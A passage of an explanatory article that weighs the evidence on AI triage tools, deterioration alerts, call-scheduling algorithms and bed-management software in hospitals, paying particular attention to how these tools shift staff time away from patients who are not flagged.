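The total hours patients spent in the departments, estimated roughly by multiplying visits by median stay, rose by about 3%. Levin and colleagues use the same measure in their economic model. Staff therefore had slightly more patients to look after at any given moment, but they had to assess, treat and discharge nearly 10% more people per shift, and those tasks take up much of a nurse's time. Part of the reduction in patients' stays may have come from staff working harder, but the analysis has no data on overtime, missed breaks or exhaustion.

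Levin and colleagues' data cast some doubt on their claim that the efficiency gains created capacity for the extra visits. If long waits had been driving people away, then after the department got faster, fewer patients should have left before staff decided what to do with them. The number who left was 1,940 before and 1,985 after, so nearly all the growth came from more people arriving. A triage tool doesn't make people come to the hospital, and a recovery in demand after the pandemic seems a more likely cause. The tool may still have helped staff handle the increase, and shorter stays could have let the departments accept ambulances they would otherwise have turned away.

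The financial gain depends on how one counts staff time. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. The researchers did not measure costs but estimated them in two ways. The first, from the viewpoint of hospital managers, treats 70% of costs as fixed, including most staff pay, and gives a gain of $12.6 million. The second charges every extra visit at the full average cost and gives a gain of $0.9 million. Most of the difference is the extra work of existing staff, which adds no cost under the first method. A hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for a tool that makes a crowded department 5% more efficient and still break even under the first method, but only $4.69 under the second.

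Several of the researchers have a stake in the answer. The economic analysis has eight authors, four of whom work for Danaher, the group behind TriageGO, or its subsidiary Radiometer, as Levin and colleagues disclose. The paper on race has seven authors, three of whom were at Beckman Coulter, another Danaher company. None of this work had a randomised control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the results. The three departments started using the tool on different dates, which makes it a little less likely that a single outside event explains the results. Relias Media also reports a similar shift from level 3 to lower levels at Johns Hopkins hospitals, which adopted the approach in 2017. The tool probably helps nurses spot critically ill patients, but its effect on everyone else is much less certain.

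### A trial with strange numbers

As reported, a trial in Istanbul has the randomised control that the TriageGO studies lack. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes 18,000 adults at a state hospital that gets about 3,000 emergency visits a day. A computer assigned 6,000 patients to each of three triage methods: Infermedica, an AI product that recommends an urgency category based on age, sex and a few symptoms; the Emergency Severity Index, the usual US scale; and the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts common in Europe. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes for a doctor with Infermedica, 25 with the US scale and 35 with Manchester.

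Even a perfect version of this trial would overstate the benefit, because all three groups were waiting for the same doctors in the same weeks. If Infermedica let nurses finish triage sooner, its patients would have joined the doctors' queue earlier, ahead of people in the other two groups. Part of the 20-minute gap would then be a delay for the Manchester patients, and that part would disappear if the hospital used Infermedica for everyone. The control groups may therefore be the patients who were slowed down. Boğa measured their waits but could not tell how long they would have waited if the hospital had not been using Infermedica. Randomly choosing one triage method for the whole department each day would avoid most of this problem.

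The trial also has problems that a better design would not fix:

- Boğa calls the patients randomised but also calls the study observational.
- Staff sorted patients into good, moderate and poor risk by their condition on arrival, using the same criteria for all three methods. Random groups should look alike, but 20.0% of the Manchester patients were at poor risk and only 9.9% of the Infermedica patients.
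- The trial excluded patients with unstable vital signs. Yet the narrow confidence interval around its result on deaths (an odds ratio of 0.39, from 0.32 to 0.47) would require roughly 500 deaths in the emergency department among the 12,000 Infermedica and Manchester patients. That is about 4% of people who were stable when they came in.
- The paper lists 57, 130 and 162 triage errors per 6,000 patients, but reviewers read only 300 charts per group. The real counts must have been around three, six or seven, and eight.
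- Every satisfaction score in the Infermedica group was between 8 and 10, and every score in the Manchester group was between 6 and 8. Thousands of real patients would surely have included a few unhappy ones in the first group.
- The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. It waived consent because the study involved nothing beyond standard care, although the hospital normally uses a different, three-colour triage system.

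Boğa urges caution and declares no ties to the companies, but the trial shouldn't count as evidence that AI triage shortens waits or saves lives until someone independent has checked the raw data.

### A simple rule in Arizona

In a more believable trial, researchers from Harvard, Oxford and the Mayo Clinic tested a rule for deciding where in the emergency department to treat each patient. The rule doesn't use AI and relies only on information that triage nurses already collect. *A simple triage fix cuts emergency department wait times by 11 minutes* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the trial ran for 13 weeks at Mayo Clinic Arizona and included more than 11,000 patients. The rule shortened stays by 11 minutes without compromising safety, and the hospital needed no new staff, equipment or software.

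That is close to the 15.6 minutes attributed to TriageGO. The hospitals differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but their similarity suggests that much of TriageGO's effect on stays could come from sending more patients to the fast track, which a hospital can do without machine learning. Sending patients to a suitable area can also reduce the work each one needs, in which case no one has to be worse off under the conservation law. But the 11 minutes is an overall figure that doesn't show the effect on displaced patients, and some people may have stayed longer because of where the rule sent them.

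Before buying a tool, a hospital would most want to see TriageGO compared with a rule like this one in the same department. That comparison would show how much the predictions add, particularly for critically ill patients, for whom a simple rule might do worse.

### Forecasts and language models

Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, compared how well a model and its nurses predicted which emergency patients would need admission. More than 500 nurses made predictions at triage over two months, covering nearly 50,000 visits at seven hospitals. The model had been trained on over a million earlier visits. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the model was accurate by itself and that adding the nurses' predictions made no significant difference.

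This doesn't mean the model could replace triage nurses, because needing a bed tonight is different from needing a doctor now. A person having a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same evening, while a frail patient with a slow infection may need a bed but can safely wait an hour. The forecast is more useful for requesting beds early. Mount Sinai had not yet used the model in live care, so the comparison didn't change any patient's place in line. No one has yet tested whether earlier bed requests shorten waits overall or only change who gets the next bed.

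Language models can use the nurse's written notes as well as numbers. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reports that, in an early test, a model picked the sicker of two emergency patients 88% of the time, about as often as a doctor (86%). Choosing an exact acuity level is harder than comparing two patients.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-V3 on the triage notes of 236 real patients at a Hong Kong hospital. Experienced nurses agreed on the correct one of five triage categories for each patient, without seeing the category originally assigned. The model matched the nurses in 54.2% of cases. This rose to 80.2% when an added search step gave the model relevant passages from Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases from a database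 of 3,000 other visits to the same hospital.

Nearly all the serious mistakes were overtriage. With the categories grouped into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, the unaided model graded 68 of the 236 patients too high and only 4 too low. In Hong Kong, an urgent patient should see a doctor within 30 minutes and a semi-urgent one within 120. Wrongly moving so many patients into a faster group makes the patients who belong there wait longer. The model would still look very safe on a test that counted only missed emergencies. The lookup step cut overtriage to 30 patients and undertriage to 3, so its main benefit would probably be shorter waits for other patients.

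Wong and Wong also checked the grades against patients' outcomes. Of 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, the system with the lookup step identified 124 and the nurses on duty identified 117, a difference of seven people at a single hospital. The model is far behind today's best, so its unaided score is a poor guide to how a current model would perform. Other tests, including *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), have found demographic bias. Because Wong and Wong worked from old records, nobody's place in the queue changed, so there were no displaced patients to measure. A live study would have to time everyone in the waiting room, including the patients the model moved down.

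Few studies of any kind of AI triage come close to that. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found that most studies were done at a single hospital. It also found a risk of undertriage and gaps in the evidence on equity and on outcomes that matter to patients.

### Duke's telephone agent

Some triage happens by phone before the patient reaches a hospital. On 3 December 2026, Hughes reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that Duke would introduce an AI voice agent at all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

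*AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share fell from 75% to 26%. The agent, called Sage and made by Ellipsis Health, asks callers for basic information and filters out requests that aren't medical, such as scheduling questions. Duke expects it to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year, roughly the work of three and a half full-time nurses. That would help sicker patients only if nurses spend the saved hours on them.

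Out of every 100 calls, 49 that used to go straight to a nurse no longer do. Many of these callers probably never needed a nurse and may now get an answer sooner. Others may still reach a nurse after the agent has taken their details, so a fall in direct calls doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in nurses' work. The published results cover calls and staff hours, but not how long diverted callers waited for help, how many gave up, or how many had a symptom that a nurse should have heard about.

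Cancer patients often have symptoms that sound minor. Yesil gives the example of a low-grade fever, which in someone on chemotherapy can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection. A patient might mention it in passing while calling to move an appointment. If the agent failed to pass on such a symptom in 1% of diverted calls, it would miss about five patients in every 1,000 calls. The pilot's headline figure would look just as good or slightly better, because each mistake also keeps a call from reaching a nurse.

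Duke could check this fairly easily. Nurses could listen to a random sample of diverted calls and count the symptoms they should have been told about. The hospital could also look up what share of diverted callers came to an emergency department within the next few days, and compare it with the share among callers before the pilot.

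## How do warning systems decide which patients staff check on?

Patients on a ward compete for staff time. Nurses on a general ward may take vital signs only every four to eight hours, and a patient can get much worse in between without anyone noticing. A deterioration alert is meant to bring someone to the bedside sooner. That visit takes time the nurse or doctor would otherwise have spent on something else, often caring for another patient.

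### From a set of readings to a visit

Developers train a model on past admissions to identify which readings tended to come before a cardiac arrest, an emergency move to intensive care or a death. The model then scores current patients repeatedly. At Duke, a model that went live in May 2025 takes in new data every 20 minutes and predicts each patient's risk over the next 12 hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the Epic Deterioration Index recalculates risk every 15 minutes. Patients in the highest-risk category trigger an alert to a rapid response team, a group trained in critical care that goes to patients in trouble on the wards (NJBIZ, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). The team examines the patient and decides whether to treat, transfer or do nothing.

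A warning system can produce a new score every 15 minutes without any new measurements. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied VitalCare, a Korean product that relies mainly on age, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. If a vital sign is missing, the software reuses the last one for up to 24 hours. If the patient has never had a particular blood test, it uses a normal value. So a patient whose vital signs busy nurses haven't measured since the morning can keep a low-risk score all afternoon.

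### What a threshold costs

Suppose a hospital has 400 inpatients, 8 of whom will deteriorate in the next day. An alert with 75% sensitivity catches 6 of the 8. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 20 of the other 392. Staff get about 26 alerts, 6 of them true. If each alert takes 20 minutes to answer, staff spend nearly 9 hours on them, or almost an hour and a half per true alert.

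If the hospital lowers the threshold, the alert catches 7 of the 8 patients, but the false-positive rate rises to 10%. Staff get 46 alerts, which take more than 15 hours, so catching the seventh patient takes nearly 7 extra hours of staff time. Whether that is worth it depends on what staff would have done with those hours, which no measure of the alert's accuracy includes.

The 9 hours come unevenly from the 374 patients without an alert. The average is less than a minute and a half each, but when a nurse with five patients spends 20 minutes on one of them, each of the other four loses 5 minutes.

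Statisticians often use Youden's index to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of stable patients who don't trigger an alert). A percentage point of either one counts equally. With 8 patients deteriorating and 392 stable, that means accepting up to 49 more false alarms, or 16 hours of visits, to catch one more deteriorating patient.

Jang and colleagues used records of 48,790 admissions to a 708-bed hospital to show how much the choice matters. The table scales their alarm rates to a hospital with 400 inpatients and again allows 20 minutes per alarm. The detection rates count observations made before an emergency rather than patients.

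| VitalCare cutoff | How chosen | Observations before an emergency that pass the cutoff | Alarms per day | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Youden's index | 78% | 77 | 26 |
| 29 | Limit on workload | 59% | 26 | 9 |
| 60 | F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms | 19% | 3 | 1 |

For the middle row, the team chose a cutoff that would produce 3 to 10 alarms a day per 100 patients, the range they took from earlier work as what staff could handle. This gave an average warning time of 219 minutes, compared with 255 using Youden's index. Several of the researchers work for AITRICS, which makes VitalCare, but they argue for accepting a lower detection rate, contrary to the usual sales pitch. Whether the range is right remains open, because it is based on how many alarms staff will tolerate and not on what other patients lose while staff respond to alarms.

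### Trials on working wards

CONCERN, a system developed at Columbia University, calculates a patient's risk from signs of nurses' worry instead of from vital signs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses who are uneasy about a patient check more often and write more comments, but colleagues rarely read those comments. CONCERN uses the timing and frequency of nurses' entries to produce an hourly risk score that the whole team can see.

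The trial of the CONCERN warning system randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% on units without it, a difference of 4 deaths per 1,000 admissions. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that patients on CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The university also announced that stays were more than half a day shorter. A correction in 2026 put the reduction in length of stay at about 4%.

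Because the trial randomised whole units, its death rates include patients whom CONCERN never flagged. If nurses had neglected those patients badly enough to cause many deaths, the rates would have been higher. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions as outcomes, but not smaller harms such as late painkillers or missed checks on other patients.

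Patients elsewhere in the hospital may also have been worse off, since every extra transfer takes up an intensive care bed. If units without CONCERN sent patients to the same intensive care unit, they may have found it full more often, which would make the system look better than it is. Liu, a doctor who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, was enthusiastic about the result but advised hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting the system.

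CONCERN could also work less well where staff are busiest. Nurses who are short of time may write fewer notes, and the patients they have least time for would then appear to be at lower risk.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, February 2026) tested screens that showed how patients' predicted risk was changing, based on continuous heart and breathing data. Patients in beds with the display on did no better than those in beds with it off. But staff moved 11% of patients into or out of display beds, and sicker patients tended to end up where the display was on. Those moves damaged the comparison, which was also between beds rather than between flagged and unflagged patients. They also show that staff treated the display as a scarce resource and gave it to patients they were already worried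 about.

Taken together, randomised trials don't settle whether predictive alerts save lives. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 trials of warning and monitoring systems. With predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a serious harm. That estimate excludes the trial of CONCERN, which covered both ordinary wards and intensive care. Alerts based on simple rules had no clear effect either. The review's explanation is that an accurate warning may change nothing if it isn't clear who should respond, or if staff already know about the problem.

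### Comparing the visited with the unvisited

Some studies that report large benefits compare flagged patients whom staff went to see with those they didn't. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised Korean trial from January 2026, followed 35,627 ward admissions, of which 2,906 triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours. About 15 of them (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 (2.07%) of the other flagged patients.

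Staff weren't required to respond to alerts, so they chose whom to see. They may have skipped patients on short-staffed shifts, when care was worse for other reasons. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone arrived would also seem to belong in the comparison group by definition. If staff had time for only half the alerts, that group includes patients they passed over to see others. The study didn't compare care for the nearly 33,000 admissions without an alert.

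The same problem affects alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early antibiotics matter. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes a study in which deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias because staff are more likely to respond promptly on well-staffed shifts and to patients who are obviously ill. A before-and-after study of another sepsis model reported a 17% reduction after adjusting for the mix of patients and for trends over time. Yin and colleagues also pooled two randomised trials of sepsis alerts in emergency departments and found that the average time to antibiotics was 11% shorter, but the data fit anything from half the usual time to one and a half times that.

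*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a regression discontinuity design to study the Epic index. Patients just above and just below the alert threshold are nearly alike, but only those above it trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

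Comparing patients who score just above the alert threshold with those just below it is much better than comparing visited patients with unvisited ones, but it can exaggerate the benefit of alerts when staff time is limited. If a nurse leaves a patient just below the threshold to answer an alert for someone one point higher, the first patient may do worse while the second does better, and both changes widen the gap between the groups. The Istanbul triage trial had a similar problem because all its groups waited for the same doctors.

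*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) evaluated Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, which sent its alerts first to nurses working remotely. They called the hospital's rapid response staff if necessary. The main analysis covered 19 hospitals that adopted the system at different times, and included only patients who crossed the alert threshold. These patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days when the system was in use.

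*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation of CHARTWatch, a warning system at a Toronto hospital. The evaluation covered 13,649 general-medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to comparison units without alerts. Deaths among general-medicine patients who weren't receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, with no clear change on the comparison units. These figures include patients the system didn't flag. Nurses used the risk scores to divide patients among themselves as well as to decide whom to monitor, so the system may have affected every nurse's workload on the ward. The death rate doesn't show how much attention low-risk patients lost.

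### When the patient in the next bed gets worse

More evidence about unflagged patients comes from cases where something other than software shifted staff attention. UChicago Medicine's *The neighborhood effect* describes a 2016 University of Chicago study of nearly 84,000 admissions to ordinary wards. In the six hours after one patient had a cardiac arrest or an urgent transfer to intensive care, the odds of a similar event for another patient on the same ward were about 18% higher. After two such events, they were about 53% higher. The other patients also tended to go home later.

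The effect is small in absolute terms. About 5% of patients had a crisis during a stay that averaged nearly four days, so the risk in any six-hour period was around a third of 1%. On a full 20-bed ward, an 18% increase means about one extra crisis for every 85 first crises. The Hospitalist reports that overall mortality among the exposed patients was no different.

Neglect is one possible cause, and the researchers suggested that doctors and nurses had been drawn away. But the ward may also have had sicker patients that day, or too few staff from the start. If understaffing were the cause, the effect should be strongest at night. Accounts of the study conflict on this point. UChicago Medicine describes a slightly higher risk at night, while The Hospitalist reports no significant increase.

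*Temporal Clustering of Critical Illness Events on Medical Wards* (2023), a larger study of 118,529 hospital stays in Toronto, suggests almost the opposite explanation. After one patient died or went to intensive care, the odds that another patient on the ward would go to intensive care in the next six hours were 67% higher. The odds of death were only 8% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Events on other wards in the same hospital made no difference, so a hospital-wide cause is unlikely. If nurses were missing signs of illness in the other patients on the ward, more of those patients should have died. Perhaps staff who had just seen one patient collapse checked the others more closely and sent them to intensive care earlier. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they could both be true on different wards.

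Newborn units provide better evidence of cause. Cheng (2024), in *The unexpected costs of expertise*, used the unplanned births of very small babies in New York City as a natural experiment. Hospitals can't predict the hour of a vaginal birth, so whether another baby was admitted in the two days before the birth is close to random. The main analysis covered 23,791 babies who were small enough to need some extra care but were not in the highest-risk group.

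After an emergency involving a very small baby in a crowded intensive care unit, the babies already there got more care. They stayed 0.6 days longer, and their bills rose by 10.7%, or about $3,650. The hospital had called in specialists for the very small baby, and they also treated the others in their usual intensive style. Cheng found no improvement in deaths or readmissions, although deaths were so rare that the study could have missed a halving or doubling of the death rate. An emergency can therefore bring other patients extra attention if the hospital has staff to call in, though that attention may not help them much. An alert that only redirects nurses already on shift does not add staff in this way.

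During the pandemic, hospitals often had no more staff to call on. Wichmann and Wichmann (2023), in *Big data evidence of the impact of COVID-19 hospitalizations on mortality rates*, studied nearly 1.5 million intensive care patients in Brazil's public system who didn't have COVID-19. Their risk of death was on average 1.3 percentage points higher than it would have been with no COVID-19 patients in the hospital's intensive care that week. The increase was 0.7 points where COVID-19 patients made up less than a fifth of intensive care patients and 9.7 points where they made up more than four-fifths.

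Staff running out of time would produce that kind of steep rise, since the queueing formulas also give sharply longer waits near full capacity. But people also put off going to hospital during the worst weeks and may have arrived sicker. The study adjusts for diagnosis, age, sex and the number of patients, but not for how full the beds were, and it couldn't test why the other patients died.

A trial that counts only deaths could miss most of what unflagged patients lose, partly because of the kinds of care staff give up first. *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain* (Bercades, Vindrola-Padros and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of overstretched wards. Nurses most often missed comfort, emotional support, mouth care and help with walking. In one study, 43% of planned medicines were more than half an hour late. All the studies were observational and 14 covered only staff's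 views, so they show what gets dropped better than how much harm it does. In intensive care, *The implications of intensive care unit capacity strain* (Kohn, Halpern and Kerlin, 2016) reports that doctors under strain spend less time on newly admitted patients and that fewer patients get appropriate treatment to prevent blood clots, but that deaths rise only slightly.

### Whom would a visit help?

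A deterioration score predicts who will get worse, but not whose outcome a visit would change. The patient with the highest score may already have a doctor at the bedside, while a visit to someone with a moderate score might catch a problem nobody has noticed.

Restless bandits are a mathematical method for choosing whom to contact, based on how much difference the contact would make. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler with few coins has to decide which machines to play. Here each person is a machine and each phone call or visit is a coin. They are called "restless" because people's situations keep changing whether or not anyone contacts them.

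Finding the best plan for everyone at once is usually infeasible. If each of 100 people can be in one of two states, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to consider. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in *Restless Bandits* (1988). It treats each person separately and supposes that staff receive a subsidy for every week they don't call that person. The person's Whittle index is the subsidy at which calling and not calling are equally good, so a higher index means a call is worth more. Staff then call the people with the highest indices until they run out of calls. The shortcut isn't always optimal, but it often comes close when there are many people to choose from.

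The best-known use in healthcare is outside hospitals, at ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening. A live call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but there are far more women than health workers can call.

This example uses three invented women who have all stopped listening. For each woman, p is the chance that she starts again next week without a call, and q is the chance that she continues for another week if she is listening. Her return adds one week of listening now. Next week she is q − p more likely to be listening than if she hadn't returned, the week after (q − p)² more likely, and so on. These add up to 1 / (1 − (q − p)) weeks. Her index is this total multiplied by the amount a call raises her chance of returning, assuming that calls don't affect women who are already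 listening.

| Woman | Returns without a call (p) | Returns with a call | Continues once listening (q) | Index, in extra weeks of listening per call | Weeks she would listen with no calls at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekha | 10% | 30% | 90% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Meena | 10% | 40% | 60% | 0.6 | 20% |
| Sunita | 2% | 5% | 82% | 0.15 | 10% |

Meena is the most likely to respond to a call, but Rekha comes first because she keeps listening afterwards. Sunita comes last, although she hears the fewest messages and in that sense needs help the most.

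Mate, Madaan and colleagues tested this approach with ARMMAN in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). They randomly assigned 23,003 women to three groups for seven weeks. Health workers called women chosen by the algorithm in one group and called women in a fixed order in another. The third group got the usual service with no extra calls. The algorithm's group had about 30% fewer drops in engagement than the others. Calling in a fixed order had no statistically significant benefit over the usual service, so the gain depended on which women were called.

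ARMMAN then adopted the system, called SAHELI, which had reached about 100,000 women by early 2023, according to *Deployed SAHELI* (Verma, Singh and colleagues). These results concern listening, which is only a proxy for health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) later found that women in the group with AI-scheduled calls were more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth and knew more about important health topics. It didn't show fewer deaths or complications.

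Before anyone calls a woman, the algorithm uses data from similar earlier participants to estimate how she will respond. If women like Sunita have seldom responded, she gets a low index and probably no call, so the programme collects little new evidence that could correct the estimate. She might not respond because she shares a phone or works long hours, and a different kind of contact could reach her.

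The calculation is correct, because the objective counts weeks of listening and a call to Rekha produces more of them. If programme staff think the messages matter more for some women, such as those with high-risk pregnancies, they can give those women's weeks more weight. In this example, Sunita would get the call only if a week of her listening had nearly seven times the weight of a week of Rekha's.

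## Where does the pressure go when software manages beds and discharges?

A patient can occupy a bed for a week, while an alert may occupy a nurse for twenty minutes, so hospitals try to predict bed shortages. Software can forecast how many beds emergency patients will need and how many will become free, match patients to beds, and flag whatever is delaying a patient's next move.

### From probabilities to beds

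King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) built a forecast for bed planners at a London teaching hospital, described in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*. Four times a day, the software retrieves the records of everyone in the emergency department and estimates each person's probability of admission. It uses twelve models, each for patients who have been there a different length of time, because the useful predictors change during a visit. Age and means of arrival matter most at first, while blood tests matter more after an hour.

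Planners mainly need to know how many patients will come up to the wards, whichever ones they are. Suppose four patients have admission probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%. These add up to 2.0, the expected number of beds. But the actual number could be anything from zero to four, so planners also need the chance of each total. Multiplying out the combinations gives these odds:

| Beds kept free | Chance that someone has no bed | Chance that a bed stays empty |
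|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% |
| 3 | 3% | 74% |

A third bed makes a shortage unlikely but will probably stand empty, when a patient coming in for surgery could have used it. The table assumes that the four admissions are independent. If one cautious doctor decides about all four patients, the expected number of admissions is still 2.0, but very high and very low totals are more likely.

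The software then adjusts for when patients will move to a ward. If each patient who needs a bed has a 70% chance of moving within four hours, the expected number in that period falls to 1.4. Finally, the software adds expected admissions among people who haven't arrived yet. If these average 0.5, the forecast is 1.9.

King and colleagues tested the forecast on 97 days in the winter of 2019–20. Its predictions of admissions in the eight hours after 4 p.m. were off by 4.0 on average, compared with 6.5 for the usual method, a six-week rolling average. With models built on later data from the pandemic, the average errors were closer, at 4.2 and 4.9. The study didn't measure whether anyone got a bed sooner.

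The allowance for time is based on how long recent patients took to reach a ward, which depends partly on how many beds were free. So in a hospital where patients usually board for nine hours, a four-hour forecast will be low however many people need a bed.

Forecasting discharges works the same way. If five ward patients each have a 40% chance of leaving by evening, planners can expect two free beds, but about a third of the time they will get fewer. There is less evidence for this half of the calculation. Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite to Lift Case Mix Index*, reports on a discharge-readiness tool that went on sale in November. The vendor's headline result is a 6.5% rise in the case mix index, which measures how complex a hospital's patients are on paper and affects what the hospital earns. The index does not measure whether patients left at the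 right time.

The next step is to match patients to beds. *Combining machine learning and optimization for the operational patient-bed assignment problem* used weather, local events and current occupancy to forecast emergency arrivals, with up to 17% less error than historical averages. Its optimiser scored up to 5.3% higher on its objective than an earlier method. Both results come from computer tests with a hospital's data.

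A matching program follows only the rules written into it. In the small bed-management problem from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, a transfer adds 1 to the running total, the same as cleaning a bed, even if it means moving a frail patient at night. Discharge also adds 1, and its only precondition is that the patient is in the bed, so the patient doesn't have to be well. That hardly matters in a puzzle for testing language models, but a hospital's version would need a clinician's approval as a precondition. Otherwise, the plan with the lowest total could make room by sending home someone who isn't well.

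### What command centres have changed

Some hospitals put the staff who act on this information together in a command centre. Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened the first of its type in the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's public health system, in November 2019. Up to 30 people sit facing eight large screens that show free beds, unfinished discharge tasks and patients who are getting worse. The data refresh every three minutes, and alerts highlight delays.

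Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, in *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (2024), compared Bradford with a hospital 15 miles away in Huddersfield. They analysed records from January 2018 to August 2021, watched the centre at work for 72 hours and interviewed staff at both sites. They found no significant change in their measures of patient flow and safety, and couldn't attribute any improvement to the centre.

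The centre may still have had an effect. The pandemic began a few months after it opened and forced both hospitals to reorganise. Late in the study, the researchers also learned that staff from Huddersfield, the comparison hospital, had visited Bradford and copied parts of the centre.

Bradford's managers and staff felt more in control, but some front-line staff felt watched and feared unwelcome interventions from the centre. Records were often out of date, so people had to check them against other systems or ask the ward. Staff outside the centre therefore did some of the work of running it, because they had to keep the screens accurate while looking after patients.

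The comparison hospitals matter because death rates fell there as well as in Bradford. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) reports that deaths in Bradford fell from 1.5% of emergency admissions before the programme to 1.1% in its last phase. At the comparison hospitals they fell from 3.3% to 2.9%, also 0.4 percentage points. The paper's statistical model gives much larger reductions, 2.5 points in Bradford and 3.1 at the comparison hospitals. A rate of 1.5% can't fall by 2.5 points, so these figures must be relative to the model's projected rates, which were based on only six months of data from before the programme.

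Readmissions within three days fell from 8.2% to 6.8% in Bradford during a project to improve patient flow, before the screens arrived. When Mebrahtu and colleagues modelled the technology alone, they found no effect on any of their safety measures.

Sutter Health, a Californian system with 27 hospitals, has reported more impressive figures. These are Sutter's own and appear in the American Hospital Association's *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow* (2026), which draws on a case study from Epic's publication EpicShare. In 2025, the three pilot hospitals cut the time from arrival to departure in the emergency department by 8%. Discharges rose by 4%, and transfers and direct admissions by 29%. Days that patients spent in hospital beyond the typical stay for their condition fell by 27%, which Sutter equates to adding 12 beds a day.

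Those 12 beds could come from patients who no longer wait all afternoon for a lift home, or from patients who leave before they are ready. Sutter's figures don't include readmissions, deaths or ward workload, which would help distinguish between these explanations. They also don't give results for its other 24 hospitals, which would be an obvious comparison. By February 2026 the centre covered 11 hospitals.

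Most of the other evidence has the same weakness. *The Feasibility and Clinical Value of Establishing Hospital Capacity Command Centres* (Suarthana and Almeida, 2023) reviewed reports on 16 centres in the US and Canada. It found improvements in boarding, length of stay and transfer times, but no randomised trials or studies with a comparison group. Bradford's falling death rate would also have looked like a gain without a comparison hospital.

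### A bed on the wrong ward

When the right ward is full, bed software can still clear the emergency department by placing patients in free beds on other wards. *Capacity Pooling in Hospitals* examined this off-service placement at a large US-style academic medical centre, where it affected 19.6% of medical and surgical patients. Staff don't choose these patients at random, so the study used instrumental variables, a method based on differences in placement that are unrelated to how ill the patient is. Being off service lengthened the rest of the stay by 22.8% and made readmission within 30 days 13.1% more likely. It had no significant effect on deaths in the hospital or on calls to the rapid response team.

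The longer stays seem to come mainly from the extra distance doctors have to walk to see these patients. A mismatch in nurses' specialties didn't appear to explain the effect. A bed-matching program could therefore reduce the harm by giving priority to free beds near the patient's own team.

Placing patients off service may also lengthen stays for patients on the right ward. *The Spillover Effects of Capacity Pooling in Hospitals* (Lim, Song and Yang, 2024) estimates that those stays get 10.9% longer when the share of patients off service rises by 10 percentage points. Suppose a hospital with 100 patients who each stay five days raises that share from 10% to 20%. The 80 patients still on the right ward would use about 44 extra bed-days, and the 10 newly off service would use about 11. Total bed-days would rise by 11%, so placing more patients off service to relieve a bed shortage would worsen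 it.

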